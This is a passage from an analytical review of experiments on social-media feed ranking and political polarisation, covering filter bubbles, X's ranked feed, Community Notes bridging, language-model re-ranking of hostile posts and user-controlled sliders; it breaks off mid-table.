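The one-sided recommender raised this measure slightly in both countries compared with random articles. By the published estimates, someone at the political centre ended up about 0.2 standard deviations further from the midpoint, while someone at either extreme hardly changed. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that moderates normally read more varied news, so a one-sided set is a bigger change for them, and that people with extreme views have little room to become more extreme. But the difference between moderates and the rest was not statistically significant in either country, so it's safer to conclude that the overall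 effect was small than that only moderates were affected.

The one-sided recommender had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their favourite party and towards the others. In Germany, the balanced recommender reduced this gap among moderates. For a centrist, it was about 5.5 points smaller on a 100-point scale than with random articles. For the most extreme participants, the estimates imply a gap about 2 points larger. The American results were too uncertain to show an effect.

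These findings are the most favourable to Pariser among the short experiments, but they are hard to interpret. For most groups, the balanced recommender led people to read nearly as many like-minded articles as the one-sided one did. With the balanced recommender, left-wing Germans read an average of 2.82 articles that their own side had liked, compared with 2.84 with the one-sided recommender and 1.22 when the articles were random. If the effect came from the amount of like-minded reading, both recommenders should have had similar effects. Ludwig and colleagues also measured opinions only minutes after the reading, so the effect may have faded by the next day.

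### Offering people the other side's news on Facebook

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) reports a longer experiment with people's own Facebook feeds, mentioned earlier for its effect on affective polarisation. The economist Ro'ee Levy recruited 37,494 Americans through Facebook advertisements in February and March 2018. He offered a random third of them four liberal news outlets to follow, such as the *New York Times* and MSNBC, and another third four conservative outlets, such as Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*. The rest received no offer.

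People could decline the offer, and Levy did not pay them to follow the outlets. About half of those who received an offer followed at least one outlet. Facebook's filter then determined which of the outlets' posts appeared in their feeds. About two months later, 17,635 people completed a final survey.

People read the other side's news when it appeared in front of them. Offering people opposing outlets raised visits to those outlets' websites by 79 per cent in the first two weeks, from a low base of 1.7 visits. The offers also changed the overall political slant of the news sites people visited, not only of those they reached through Facebook. The effect shrank over the following weeks but was still present after twelve.

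Levy found no effect on political opinions, even though the offers of liberal and conservative outlets made the two groups' feeds differ considerably in slant. The difference was 36 per cent as large as the usual one between liberals' and conservatives' feeds. The offers did slightly change feelings about the parties. Affective polarisation was 0.03 standard deviations lower among people offered opposing outlets than among those offered agreeing ones. Because only about half accepted, Levy estimates that the effect on those who did was about twice as large.

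Among people who accepted opposing outlets, the gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about one point on a 100-point scale. The same gap grew by only 4 to 11 points nationally between 1996 and 2016, depending on which surveys are counted, so a one-point change in two months is noticeable if it lasts. The comparison with people who received no offer is less reliable, because that group was more likely to complete the final survey.

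Levy's results on affective polarisation appear to conflict with those of Nyhan and colleagues, but the two experiments changed different things. Levy added news reports from the other side. Nyhan and colleagues removed posts of all kinds from a person's own side, and Facebook filled much of the space with posts from neutral sources. Showing people fewer posts from their own side may do little unless posts from the other side replace them. Effects this small may also appear in some experiments and not in others partly by chance. Ludwig and colleagues found an effect on opinions but no effect of one-sided news on feelings, which is the reverse of Levy's result.

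Levy also found evidence for Pariser's second premise. In the two weeks after the offers, people offered agreeing outlets saw 64 extra posts from them, while people offered opposing outlets saw 31. Facebook's filter showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets even when they had followed those outlets, probably because it had learned from people's earlier behaviour. The reduction was larger than the one Bakshy and colleagues measured for friends' posts in 2014, perhaps because Levy studied news outlets.

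### Turning ranking on and off on X

In the summer of 2023, users of X could switch between the ranked For You feed and a chronological one. This allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and complete a second survey. The final sample of 4,965 people spent about seven weeks on their assigned feeds.

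Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments. In one, some users of the chronological feed switched to the ranked feed while others kept the chronological one. In the other, some users of the ranked feed switched to the chronological one.

| Measure after seven weeks | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched to ranked | Started ranked, stayed | Started ranked, switched to chronological |
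|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top priorities matching Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Think criminal investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning ranking on moved people to the right on all the political measures in the table, while turning it off had no significant effect on any of them. An index combining all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction when ranking was turned on (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21). If a hundred people stood in order from left to right, a shift of this size would move the person in the middle past about five others.

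Turning ranking on did not change which party people supported or their affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues think these are harder to change in seven weeks than an opinion about a recent event. However, other researchers have changed affective polarisation on X by re-ranking hostile posts.

To see why opinions moved, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that collected the first 100 posts in each feed, then sorted the posts with a language model. The ranked feed had more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1 per cent against 14.6) and more posts from political activists (27.3 against 21.5). It had less than half the share of posts from news organisations (11.3 against 26.7). It also had more liberal posts, but only by about one percentage point.

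The researchers found that people who switched to ranking became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts the ranked feed had shown them. People who switched ranking off kept the accounts they already followed, so the activists' posts stayed in their feeds.

An invented user, Maya, illustrates the asymmetry between turning ranking on and turning it off. She follows 40 accounts on X and reads them in date order. After she turns ranking on, X shows her posts from an activist she has never heard of, and she follows him and three similar accounts. If she later turns ranking off, her feed still includes posts from those four activists.

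The data from real users fit this explanation reasonably well. The researchers compared what people's chronological feeds would contain after seven weeks. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, or about 60 per cent higher in relative terms, for people who had switched to ranking than for people who had never used it during the experiment. This is experimental evidence that ranking can change whom people follow, an effect the Facebook studies could not measure.

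In the first table column, people who stayed on the chronological feed were clearly to the left of the other three groups, and people who had switched to ranking were close to those who had used it all along. We would expect this pattern if exposure to ranking moves opinions fairly quickly and the change then persists.

The asymmetry could also come partly from differences between the people in the two groups, rather than from the accounts they followed. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the results held, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who like to control what they read may be more likely to choose a chronological feed, and may also react differently when they lose it. Because the feeds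 were randomly assigned, the effect of turning ranking on is still credible for people who had chosen the chronological feed, but we cannot tell from it how the default users would have responded to ranking when they first met it.

The result also rests on a fairly small group. The experiment had 1,206 participants who started on the chronological feed, and the researchers could collect the followed accounts of 556 of them. Across the whole sample, about 85 per cent said they mostly kept to their assigned feed. These numbers are reasonable for an experiment run without a platform's cooperation, but another team should repeat it, particularly because X has changed its ranking many times since 2023.

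### Persuasion or a personalised bubble

The X experiment supports the claim that a feed can change opinions, but that is not enough to establish Pariser's argument. If filter bubbles changed opinions, they should push liberals further left and conservatives further right.

Suppose ten liberals each score −2 on a scale of opinion and ten conservatives each score +2. A bubble that strengthened everyone's views might move them to −2.2 and +2.2. The average would stay at 0, but the gap between the groups would grow from 4 to 4.4. A feed that favoured conservative posts for everyone might instead move them to −1.8 and +2.2, which would raise the average to 0.2 but leave the gap at 4. A newspaper with a conservative owner could have the second effect without personalising what each reader sees.

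X's feed in 2023 was more like the newspaper. Ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and Independents. Democrats therefore saw more from the other side, the opposite of a filter bubble. The feed also did not make people who were already liberal more liberal.

But the shift in opinions came mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. In the invented example, that would leave the liberals at −2 and move the conservatives to +2.2, so the gap would grow to 4.2. Persuasion that works on only one side can therefore drive the two sides apart on policy, even when the feed isn't tailored to what each person likes. The sample was too small to measure the difference between the parties precisely.

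The feed did resemble a bubble in one way, because X's ranking promoted activists from both sides but promoted those from the reader's own side more strongly. Republicans who moved to the right may have done so because the ranking showed them more of what they already agreed with, because it favoured conservative posts in general, or both. The experiment cannot separate these causes, since it switched the whole ranking on or off at once. However, the overall movement was in one direction, which Pariser's second premise does not predict.

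The difference affects what would help. Showing each reader more from the other side might reduce a personalised bubble. But if a platform's ranking favours one side for all its users, readers and regulators need to know what it favours overall. Comparing two people's feeds, as Pariser did with his friends' searches for BP, could miss that slant because both feeds might lean the same way.

### What the null results can miss

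The simplest objection to the experiments that found no effect is that they were too short, since small effects could build up over years. Suppose a one-sided feed moves someone by 0.01 standard deviations every three months, which is too little for even the large Facebook experiment to detect. If none of it faded, the total after ten years would be 0.4, a substantial change. If half of the accumulated effect faded every three months, the total would never exceed 0.02. No experiment has followed people for long enough to show which is closer to the truth. Nyhan and colleagues note that the effects of political information are often temporary, and they found no sign that the results differed between new and long-standing Facebook users. Neither point settles the question, because every participant had already used Facebook before the experiment began.

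The X experiment strengthens this objection in one respect. If a ranked feed changes whom people follow, researchers cannot measure its effect by taking it away later. That could explain why the Meta experiment with chronological feeds found no effect on attitudes. It explains the result from Nyhan and colleagues less well, because they moved down all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, including any that Facebook had once suggested, so participants could not go on seeing the same accounts as before. Habits of mind formed over years are a more plausible explanation for that result than the accounts people already followed.

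Some critics also distrust the Facebook experiments because Meta's staff helped write the code and the researchers relied on Facebook's own software to decide who was liberal or conservative. If that software made many mistakes, the experiment would have changed people's feeds less accurately than it seemed to. But the academics published their plan before they saw the data, took no money from Meta, and did not give it the power to block the results. The strongest reply is that independent teams have found similar results. Gauthier and colleagues, who had no help from X, also found that turning ranking off did not change people's views.

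A company can also change its ranking during a study, as Meta did when it made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the 2020 election. If those changes held back misleading or inflammatory posts, the experiment with chronological feeds compared those feeds with an unusually mild ranked feed, and would understate the effect of ordinary ranking. Gauthier and colleagues list undisclosed changes like these among the common limits of such research, including their own.

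The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues is less exposed to this problem, because both groups had the same emergency ranking and the only difference was that one group saw fewer like-minded posts. In the ordinary feeds, the share of like-minded posts stayed at about 54 per cent throughout, but their tone may still have changed. If the emergency ranking had removed the angriest like-minded posts from everyone's feeds, the experiment would have cut mostly harmless ones, and a null result would be weaker evidence about a normal year.

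A more basic objection, which Milli and colleagues raised about research on X, is that people learn to write what ranking rewards, and their posts then appear in chronological feeds too. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone.

Suppose 10 per cent of political posts on a platform without ranking are hostile. The company introduces ranking, which gives hostile posts more readers, and writers respond by posting more of them, until 30 per cent of political posts are hostile. Researchers then give a few thousand people a chronological feed. Those people see 30 per cent hostile posts, while people with the ranked feed see 33 per cent. The experiment measures an effect of 3 percentage points, but introducing ranking actually raised the share of hostile posts people see by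 23 points. If hostile posts made readers angrier, both groups would be angrier than they would have been without ranking, and comparing them would show almost no difference.

Readers can also pass an experiment's effects on to one another. In Levy's study, people offered opposing outlets shared about twice as many posts from those outlets as people who received no offer. Some of those posts would have reached friends who were outside the study or in a different group.

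Liu and colleagues accept a version of this criticism. They note that their experiments, like nearly all research on YouTube, treated the supply of videos as more or less fixed, although video makers respond to what attracts viewers.

Clementson's argument comes from a commentary rather than an experiment, and the size of the effect on writers is unknown. It is also about ranking in general, so it does not support the claim that a one-sided feed changes the person reading it. Ranking that made writers on every side angrier could harm public debate even if every reader saw a balanced feed. To test the argument, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole groups of connected people, so that writers and their readers had the same ranking, and then compare what the groups wrote.

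## Ranking methods meant to cut noise and let other views in

Pariser's fifth premise ends with a demand that companies build their filters differently. The demand rests on values, but it also assumes that a better filter is possible. In the cycle-lane thread, a better filter would show Farid, who supports the lane, the shopkeeper's count of her customers but not the garden-furniture advert or the repeated comment.

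Researchers have tried three main methods. Variety re-ranking moves down posts that resemble others already in the feed. Bridging-based ranking moves up posts approved by people who usually disagree with each other. The newest method uses a language model to analyse each post, then moves hostile posts down and constructive ones up.

### Variety re-ranking

Variety re-ranking began as a way to make search results less repetitive. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed filling the list one item at a time. Each candidate gains points for relevance and loses points for resembling something already on the list. For a feed, the formula is

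*score = λ × predicted interest − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar post already chosen*

The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets the balance between interest in a post and how different the post is from those already chosen. At 1, the software ranks by interest alone, and at 0 it ranks by difference alone.

Suppose the software must choose three of five posts for the feed of someone who supports the cycle lane. It picks A first because A has the highest predicted interest. The last column gives the other posts' scores after A is picked, with λ at 0.7.

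| Post | Predicted interest | Similarity to A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A supporter says the lane will make the street safer | 0.90 | – | Chosen first |
| B. Another supporter makes almost the same point | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| C. A supporter says the lane will cut pollution | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| D. The shopkeeper reports her count of customers | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| E. A friend shares a recipe for lentil soup | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 |

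The score for C, for example, is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.41. Each of the other posts resembles A at least as closely as it resembles any other post, so these scores stay the same as the feed fills up.

Ranking by interest alone would give her A, B and C, all posts from supporters and two of them nearly identical. Re-ranking gives her A, C and E, which removes the repetition, but E is a recipe, and the shopkeeper's post comes last. That post would reach the top three only if λ fell below a third, and even then it would rank below the recipe.

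Her post loses points because it is about the same cycle lane as A, while the recipe resembles nothing else in the feed. Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, note that recommender systems usually treat variety as a mixture of topics, such as the coronavirus and a farmers' strike. For a newspaper, variety means different opinions about the coronavirus. Software can also make the opposite mistake and count two documents on the same side as varied because they use different arguments and wording, as Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. Post C gets into the feed this way.

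One remedy is to change what counts as similar. If two posts score 1 for similarity when they take the same side on the lane and 0 otherwise, the shopkeeper's score rises to 0.42 and she takes second place. Another is to set a quota. For chatbots that look up documents before answering, Yang, Dong and colleagues built a tool that selects two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) tested news re-rankers designed to produce a target mix of political parties and of positive and negative articles.

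Both remedies need software that can tell which side a post is on, and neither checks the quality of the opposing post. An insult to cyclists would replace the shopkeeper's count if the insult had a higher predicted interest.

### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking tries to find good posts by favouring those approved by people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, most of whom worked for Twitter, described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), titled after the programme's name at the time.

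A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The software looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings in this formula:

*predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

The software infers viewpoints from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics, and gives similar numbers to people who rate the same notes alike. If a rater and a note are on the same side, their numbers have the same sign, and the product of the two raises the predicted rating. The product therefore accounts for approval from a note's own side, and the note's helpfulness score reflects the approval that remains. A note with a score of at least 0.40 is eligible for publication, and a note with a score of −0.08 or below is marked as unhelpful.

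In the invented example below, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of 1 and right-leaning raters −1. The overall average is 0.3, and all raters are equally lenient.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 8 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Share of all raters who found it helpful | 80% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
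| Note's helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.45 |

For Note 1, the formula gives 1 (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) for a left-leaning rater and 0 (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5) for a right-leaning one, which matches their ratings. Note 1 would win a simple vote, but only because more left-leaning people took part. Note 2 has the higher helpfulness score because both sides mostly liked it.

The real software scores notes more cautiously. It penalises large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so it attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint first. The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. With eight real ratings, Note 2 would score 0.45 × 8 ÷ (8 + 8.97), or 0.21. It would need 72 ratings of the same kind to reach 0.40. In this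 example, even a note that every rater called helpful would need 12.

This caution keeps out notes that only a few friends have rated, but it is slow. According to Laprevotte, X publishes 9 per cent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, when most misleading posts have already had their largest audience. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm in 2025, reports publishing 6 per cent. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. Applied to 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published an additional 35,945, which a sample of raters judged about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule published. It would have published only about three-quarters of the notes that X published, and those a median of 0.9 hours earlier, so much of the delay would remain.

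Bridging uses the same sort of information as GroupLens, but to give each item one score for everyone. GroupLens used Ben's and Carla's ratings to predict what Ann would like. Community Notes estimates how much of each rating comes from shared viewpoint and sets that part aside when it scores the note. It is a shared filter, so two readers of the same post see the same note.

Wojcik and colleagues showed misleading tweets to a sample of Twitter users, some with notes the algorithm had selected and some without. People who saw a note were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier round, Democrats rated the algorithm's choices about 3 percentage points more helpful than those of simpler methods, and Republicans about 10 points. On Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25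 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet the tweets.

These results concern corrections to single posts, and ranking a whole feed is harder. A misleading post stays visible even with a note attached, but a bridging rule for a feed would decide which posts people see. It would also have to rely on likes or similar signals, since few readers would rate every post as helpful or unhelpful.

The method also depends on correctly identifying who disagrees with whom. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings, using two viewpoint numbers per person instead of one. The first matched left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people by left and right, X had published 71.5 per cent of those closest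 to neutral on the second number, but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest from neutral.

Some of those unpublished notes may have been poor, and Andreou and Sirivianos do not say that X should have published them. But suppose left-wing and right-wing raters who trust the health service approve of a note about vaccines, while distrustful raters on both sides reject it. The note has support from both left and right, but X's model has no number to represent the split over trust.

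### A language model that reads the posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to judge posts and tested the method on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a web browser. They installed an extension that caught the For You feed before it appeared on screen and sent it to the researchers' server. The server picked out the political posts, and a language model checked each one for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, support for undemocratic practices, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

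A post saying that a tax rise would ruin small shops would probably have none of these features, whichever party its author supported. A post saying that the other party's voters are traitors, that nobody should work with them, and that the government should ignore any judge who rules for them might have four of them. The method therefore does not sort posts by party, although it could still rate one party's posts as hostile more often.

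Two separate experiments each lasted ten days. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days as a baseline. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down people's feeds in one experiment and added hostile posts from the reader's own side in the other. Each experiment had a comparison group whose feeds stayed the same.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
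| Participants, including the comparison group | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Plausible range | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The effects were small and their uncertainty ranges nearly included zero, but they went in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts were the cause. They did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. People shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness when asked in their feeds, but not in the final survey. Reposts, likes and time spent did not change significantly. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no difference in their experience of X, so few could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

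Nyhan and colleagues found no such effect when Facebook cut like-minded posts by a third for three months. The most likely explanation is that Facebook moved down everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photographs, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted posts that attacked opponents or democratic rules. Timing may also have contributed, because Piccardi and colleagues asked their final questions the day after the experiment ended, during a presidential campaign, and do not know how long the change lasted.

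The experiment is good evidence about hostile posts but weaker support for Pariser, because he complained about missing viewpoints and the extension added none. It removed some noise and left people feeling slightly warmer towards their opponents, though they may never have read those opponents' arguments.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared several ranking designs, including some that added posts. They invited other researchers to propose rankings, had a panel of judges assess the entries, and tested three of them alongside two they chose themselves. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 Americans. A browser extension changed what most of them saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, while about 2,700 kept the ordinary rankings as a comparison group.

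| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model thought both Republicans and Democrats would value | Not significant |
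| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of the feed with surprising posts, such as a conservative supporting a Democrat | Not significant |
| Add News | Added reports from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, on subjects similar to those in the reader's feed | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The figures are in standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt warmer towards opponents and partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. People's general trust in others rose by 1.7 points on another 100-point scale.

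Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, support for political violence or empathy with the other side. Even the ranking that added news reports did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

The researchers listed ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the ten would pass the usual significance test about two times in five. The polarisation result only just passed, so it would be weak evidence alone. It is more convincing because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the size of the effect is close to what Levy found when he offered people opposing news outlets and to what Piccardi and colleagues found on X.

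People also spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If a company has tuned its ranking to hold people's attention, an outsider's changes should reduce the time they spend, as happened on Facebook. The increase on X suggests that its ranking at the time was not the best one even for the company's own purposes. People who had the Diverse Approval ranking, however, spent less time on X.

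The third was a survey index of people's experiences, which asked whether they had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. It got worse by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the fall, while the ranking that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones had no significant effect. Adding posts from accounts people had not chosen may annoy them more than reordering the posts they would have seen. Stray and colleagues also suggest that news is often depressing and that people dislike having their assumptions contradicted. If so, some of the discomfort comes from the posts Pariser wanted people to see.

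### Turning down the loudest accounts

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so researchers don't have to work around the company's ranking. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, a team led by William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University, reported an experiment with 2,000 American users. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, each user had a feed that ranked posts by engagement, a chronological feed, or a feed that made extreme and very frequent posters less prominent.

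According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), a Bluesky feed ranked by engagement contained roughly 37 per cent more political content and moral outrage than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Users of the engagement feed came to think that people in their network were more hostile to the other party. A third, diversified feed contained less toxic material than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The three feeds did not differ significantly in how much people posted, liked or shared.

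Accounts of how the third feed worked conflict. The university's news release says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, says the feed made no judgement about content and "merely turned down the volume" on some accounts. If so, a platform could cut hostility without deciding what counts as hostile. But if the feed did rank posts by their content, the experiment is closer to the language-model tests, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from turning down those accounts.

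Neither version aims to show readers more of the other side. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the experiment could not test how the feed would work where the two parties are more evenly represented. The idea is still attractive because constant posting is a kind of noise that has little to do with opinion.

### Whether small effects matter

The gap between Americans' feelings about the two parties has widened by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-point reduction as reversing two and a half years of polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues compare their result to about three years. These comparisons make the effects sound larger than they are, because 0.6 points a year is a slow change. After a reduction of this size, someone who had rated their own party at 75 and the other at 25 would still rate them about 48 points apart.

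The experiments may understate what a platform could do. The extensions worked only in web browsers, and most people use social media on their phones. Participants' friends kept their old feeds, and writers had no reason to change what they wrote. If a platform's ranking rewarded careful posts for everyone, more people might write them, by Clementson's argument about the supply of posts. But writers might also learn to score well with the language model while being as unpleasant as before, much as some on X learned to write posts that attract replies. No experiment has yet changed the ranking for everyone and measured which happens.

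Even a small benefit could justify these rankings, since they appear to cost companies little, but companies may still see no reason to adopt them. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, Jason Burton, who ran another experiment with alternatives to engagement ranking, says such rankings can improve public deliberation. He and his colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary, because platforms might avoid rankings that threaten their business.

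### Who decides what is constructive

All of these methods depend on someone's judgement, but at different points. Re-ranking for variety requires a definition of similarity. In bridging, raters judge each note, but X's engineers chose the threshold of 0.40 and chose to represent viewpoint with a single number. With a language model, the researchers choose which qualities count and the model identifies which posts have them.

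The model's errors can be hard to notice. Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance until they discovered that their detection software was mostly responding to the length of comments. They also dropped the software's measures of profanity and sexual language, which too often flagged constructive posts. For Diverse Approval, they did not systematically check whether the model correctly predicted what Republicans and Democrats would value. A reader could easily have mistaken its selections for real common ground, although no actual Republican or Democrat had approved them.

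Choosing the qualities is just as contentious. Piccardi and colleagues counted opposition to cooperation between the parties as a sign of hostility, but a voter may have good reasons for wanting her party to reject a particular deal, and saying so is a normal part of politics. They moved a post down only if it had at least four of the eight features, which gives her some protection when she expresses one firm opinion.

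Openness about how a ranking method works helps more than any particular list. X publishes the code and data for Community Notes, so both Laprevotte and the team of Andreou and Sirivianos could find its faults without the company's permission. Stray and colleagues published the full instructions they gave the model for Challenging Stereotypes. A company that used a language model privately could change such instructions at any time, and its users would have no way to compare the results.

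### Common ground and justified dissent

Even if the software made no mistakes, bridging would have a harder problem, because it rewards what both sides already accept, and both sides can be wrong. Suppose that in a town divided over the cycle lane, both camps enjoy the yearly fireworks, and a vet posts that the display has injured animals at the local stables. Most people in both camps might mark her post as unhelpful, so it would get a low score, while a cheerful photograph of the fireworks would get a high one. Törnberg gives a similar warning on a national scale, remarking that American politics was calm in the 1950s partly because it excluded questions about some people's rights.

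The original Community Notes software also discouraged dissent among its raters. After a first round of scoring, it dropped anyone whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66 per cent of the time. This was meant to exclude careless and malicious raters, but it would also have excluded thoughtful people who often disagreed with the consensus. Andreou and Sirivianos cite recent work arguing that moderation by consensus pushes minority raters towards the majority's view.

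Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not to end it. This is a fair answer for their rankings based on tone, because a civil post can make a radical demand. The vet could rank higher in a feed that rewards reasoning and compassion. The answer is less convincing for Diverse Approval, which favours posts that both sides would value, and for Challenging Stereotypes, which excluded posts with strongly partisan framing from either side. Ranking by tone is not entirely neutral either, since people who have suffered an injustice are more likely to be angry about it.

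The risk is much smaller when bridging decides only part of what people see. Community Notes adds a line beneath a post and leaves the post where it was. A platform could also reserve a few places in each feed for bridging posts and fill the rest in other ways, so the vet's followers would still hear from her.

### Whether people want variety

In *Presenting Diverse Political Opinions* (2010), Sean Munson and Paul Resnick varied how many agreeing and challenging items people saw in lists of political opinion, and asked how satisfied they were. Some people sought out diverse opinions, while others disliked being challenged and preferred items they agreed with. Putting the agreeable items first or highlighting them did not make the second group more satisfied overall.

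Mulder and colleagues re-ranked opinion pieces for more than 2,000 users of Blendle, a Dutch news service, so that each list on a subject such as the coronavirus or the American elections contained a wider range of viewpoints. People read about as much from these lists as from lists ranked only for relevance. Whether an article had a picture, and how many hearts other readers had given it, affected clicks more clearly than the ranking did. In an earlier, smaller study, people said they were less likely to read varied lists, so they may tolerate variety better than they expect to. But Blendle's users had chosen a service for reading journalism, and people who open Facebook to look at photographs may be less patient with varied lists.

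The drop in user experience in Stray and colleagues' study was small, but it fits this doubt. People seem more willing to accept a less hostile feed than one with unfamiliar posts added. The two groups that Munson and Resnick found would probably disagree most about the added posts.

A single value of λ would therefore suit some readers much better than others, and the same person may want different values at different times. In a 1998 pilot, Carbonell and Goldstein gave five students both a standard search ranking and one that favoured variety. Four chose the varied ranking for a search task. They found it better for getting an overview, and the standard ranking better for looking closely at related documents. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested starting with λ at about 0.3 and raising it to 0.7 once the searcher knew the subject, and they wanted the searcher to set it.

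## Giving readers control over the filter

Carbonell and Goldstein wanted searchers to set the balance between interest and variety themselves. Readers can do that only if they know there is a filter and can reach its settings. Pariser complained that users of personalised services had neither this knowledge nor this access. Companies could address this by showing readers what the software has inferred about them, or by letting them adjust the filter or turn it off.

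### Sliders that show what the filter has inferred

Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, built a recommender for American political news and gave half of its users a panel of sliders. They recruited 146 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, between September and December 2021. Of these, 44 failed attention checks, which left 51 in each group.

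The recommender drew on articles from 41 outlets, each with a score from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). Participants first gave their opinions on eleven subjects, such as guns and taxes, and said how much each interested them. The software used the answers to make its first predictions, then ranked articles by this formula:

*score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × match with the reader's interests and politics*

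People saw one article at a time and voted articles up or down until they had voted on 30, which took about an hour. One group could only vote. The other group also had two sliders for each subject. One showed the average slant of the 200 top-ranked articles, and the other showed how many of them were about that subject. A reader who thought her articles on taxes leaned too far left could drag the slant slider to the right, and the software immediately re-ranked all the articles. The slider panel opened by itself after every five articles and after three down-votes in a row.

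The researchers measured how extreme each person's recommendations were by their average distance from 0 on the slant scale, then divided people into thirds by where they started.

| Starting recommendations | Change in extremeness, votes only | Change in extremeness, votes and sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | −0.12 | +0.15 |
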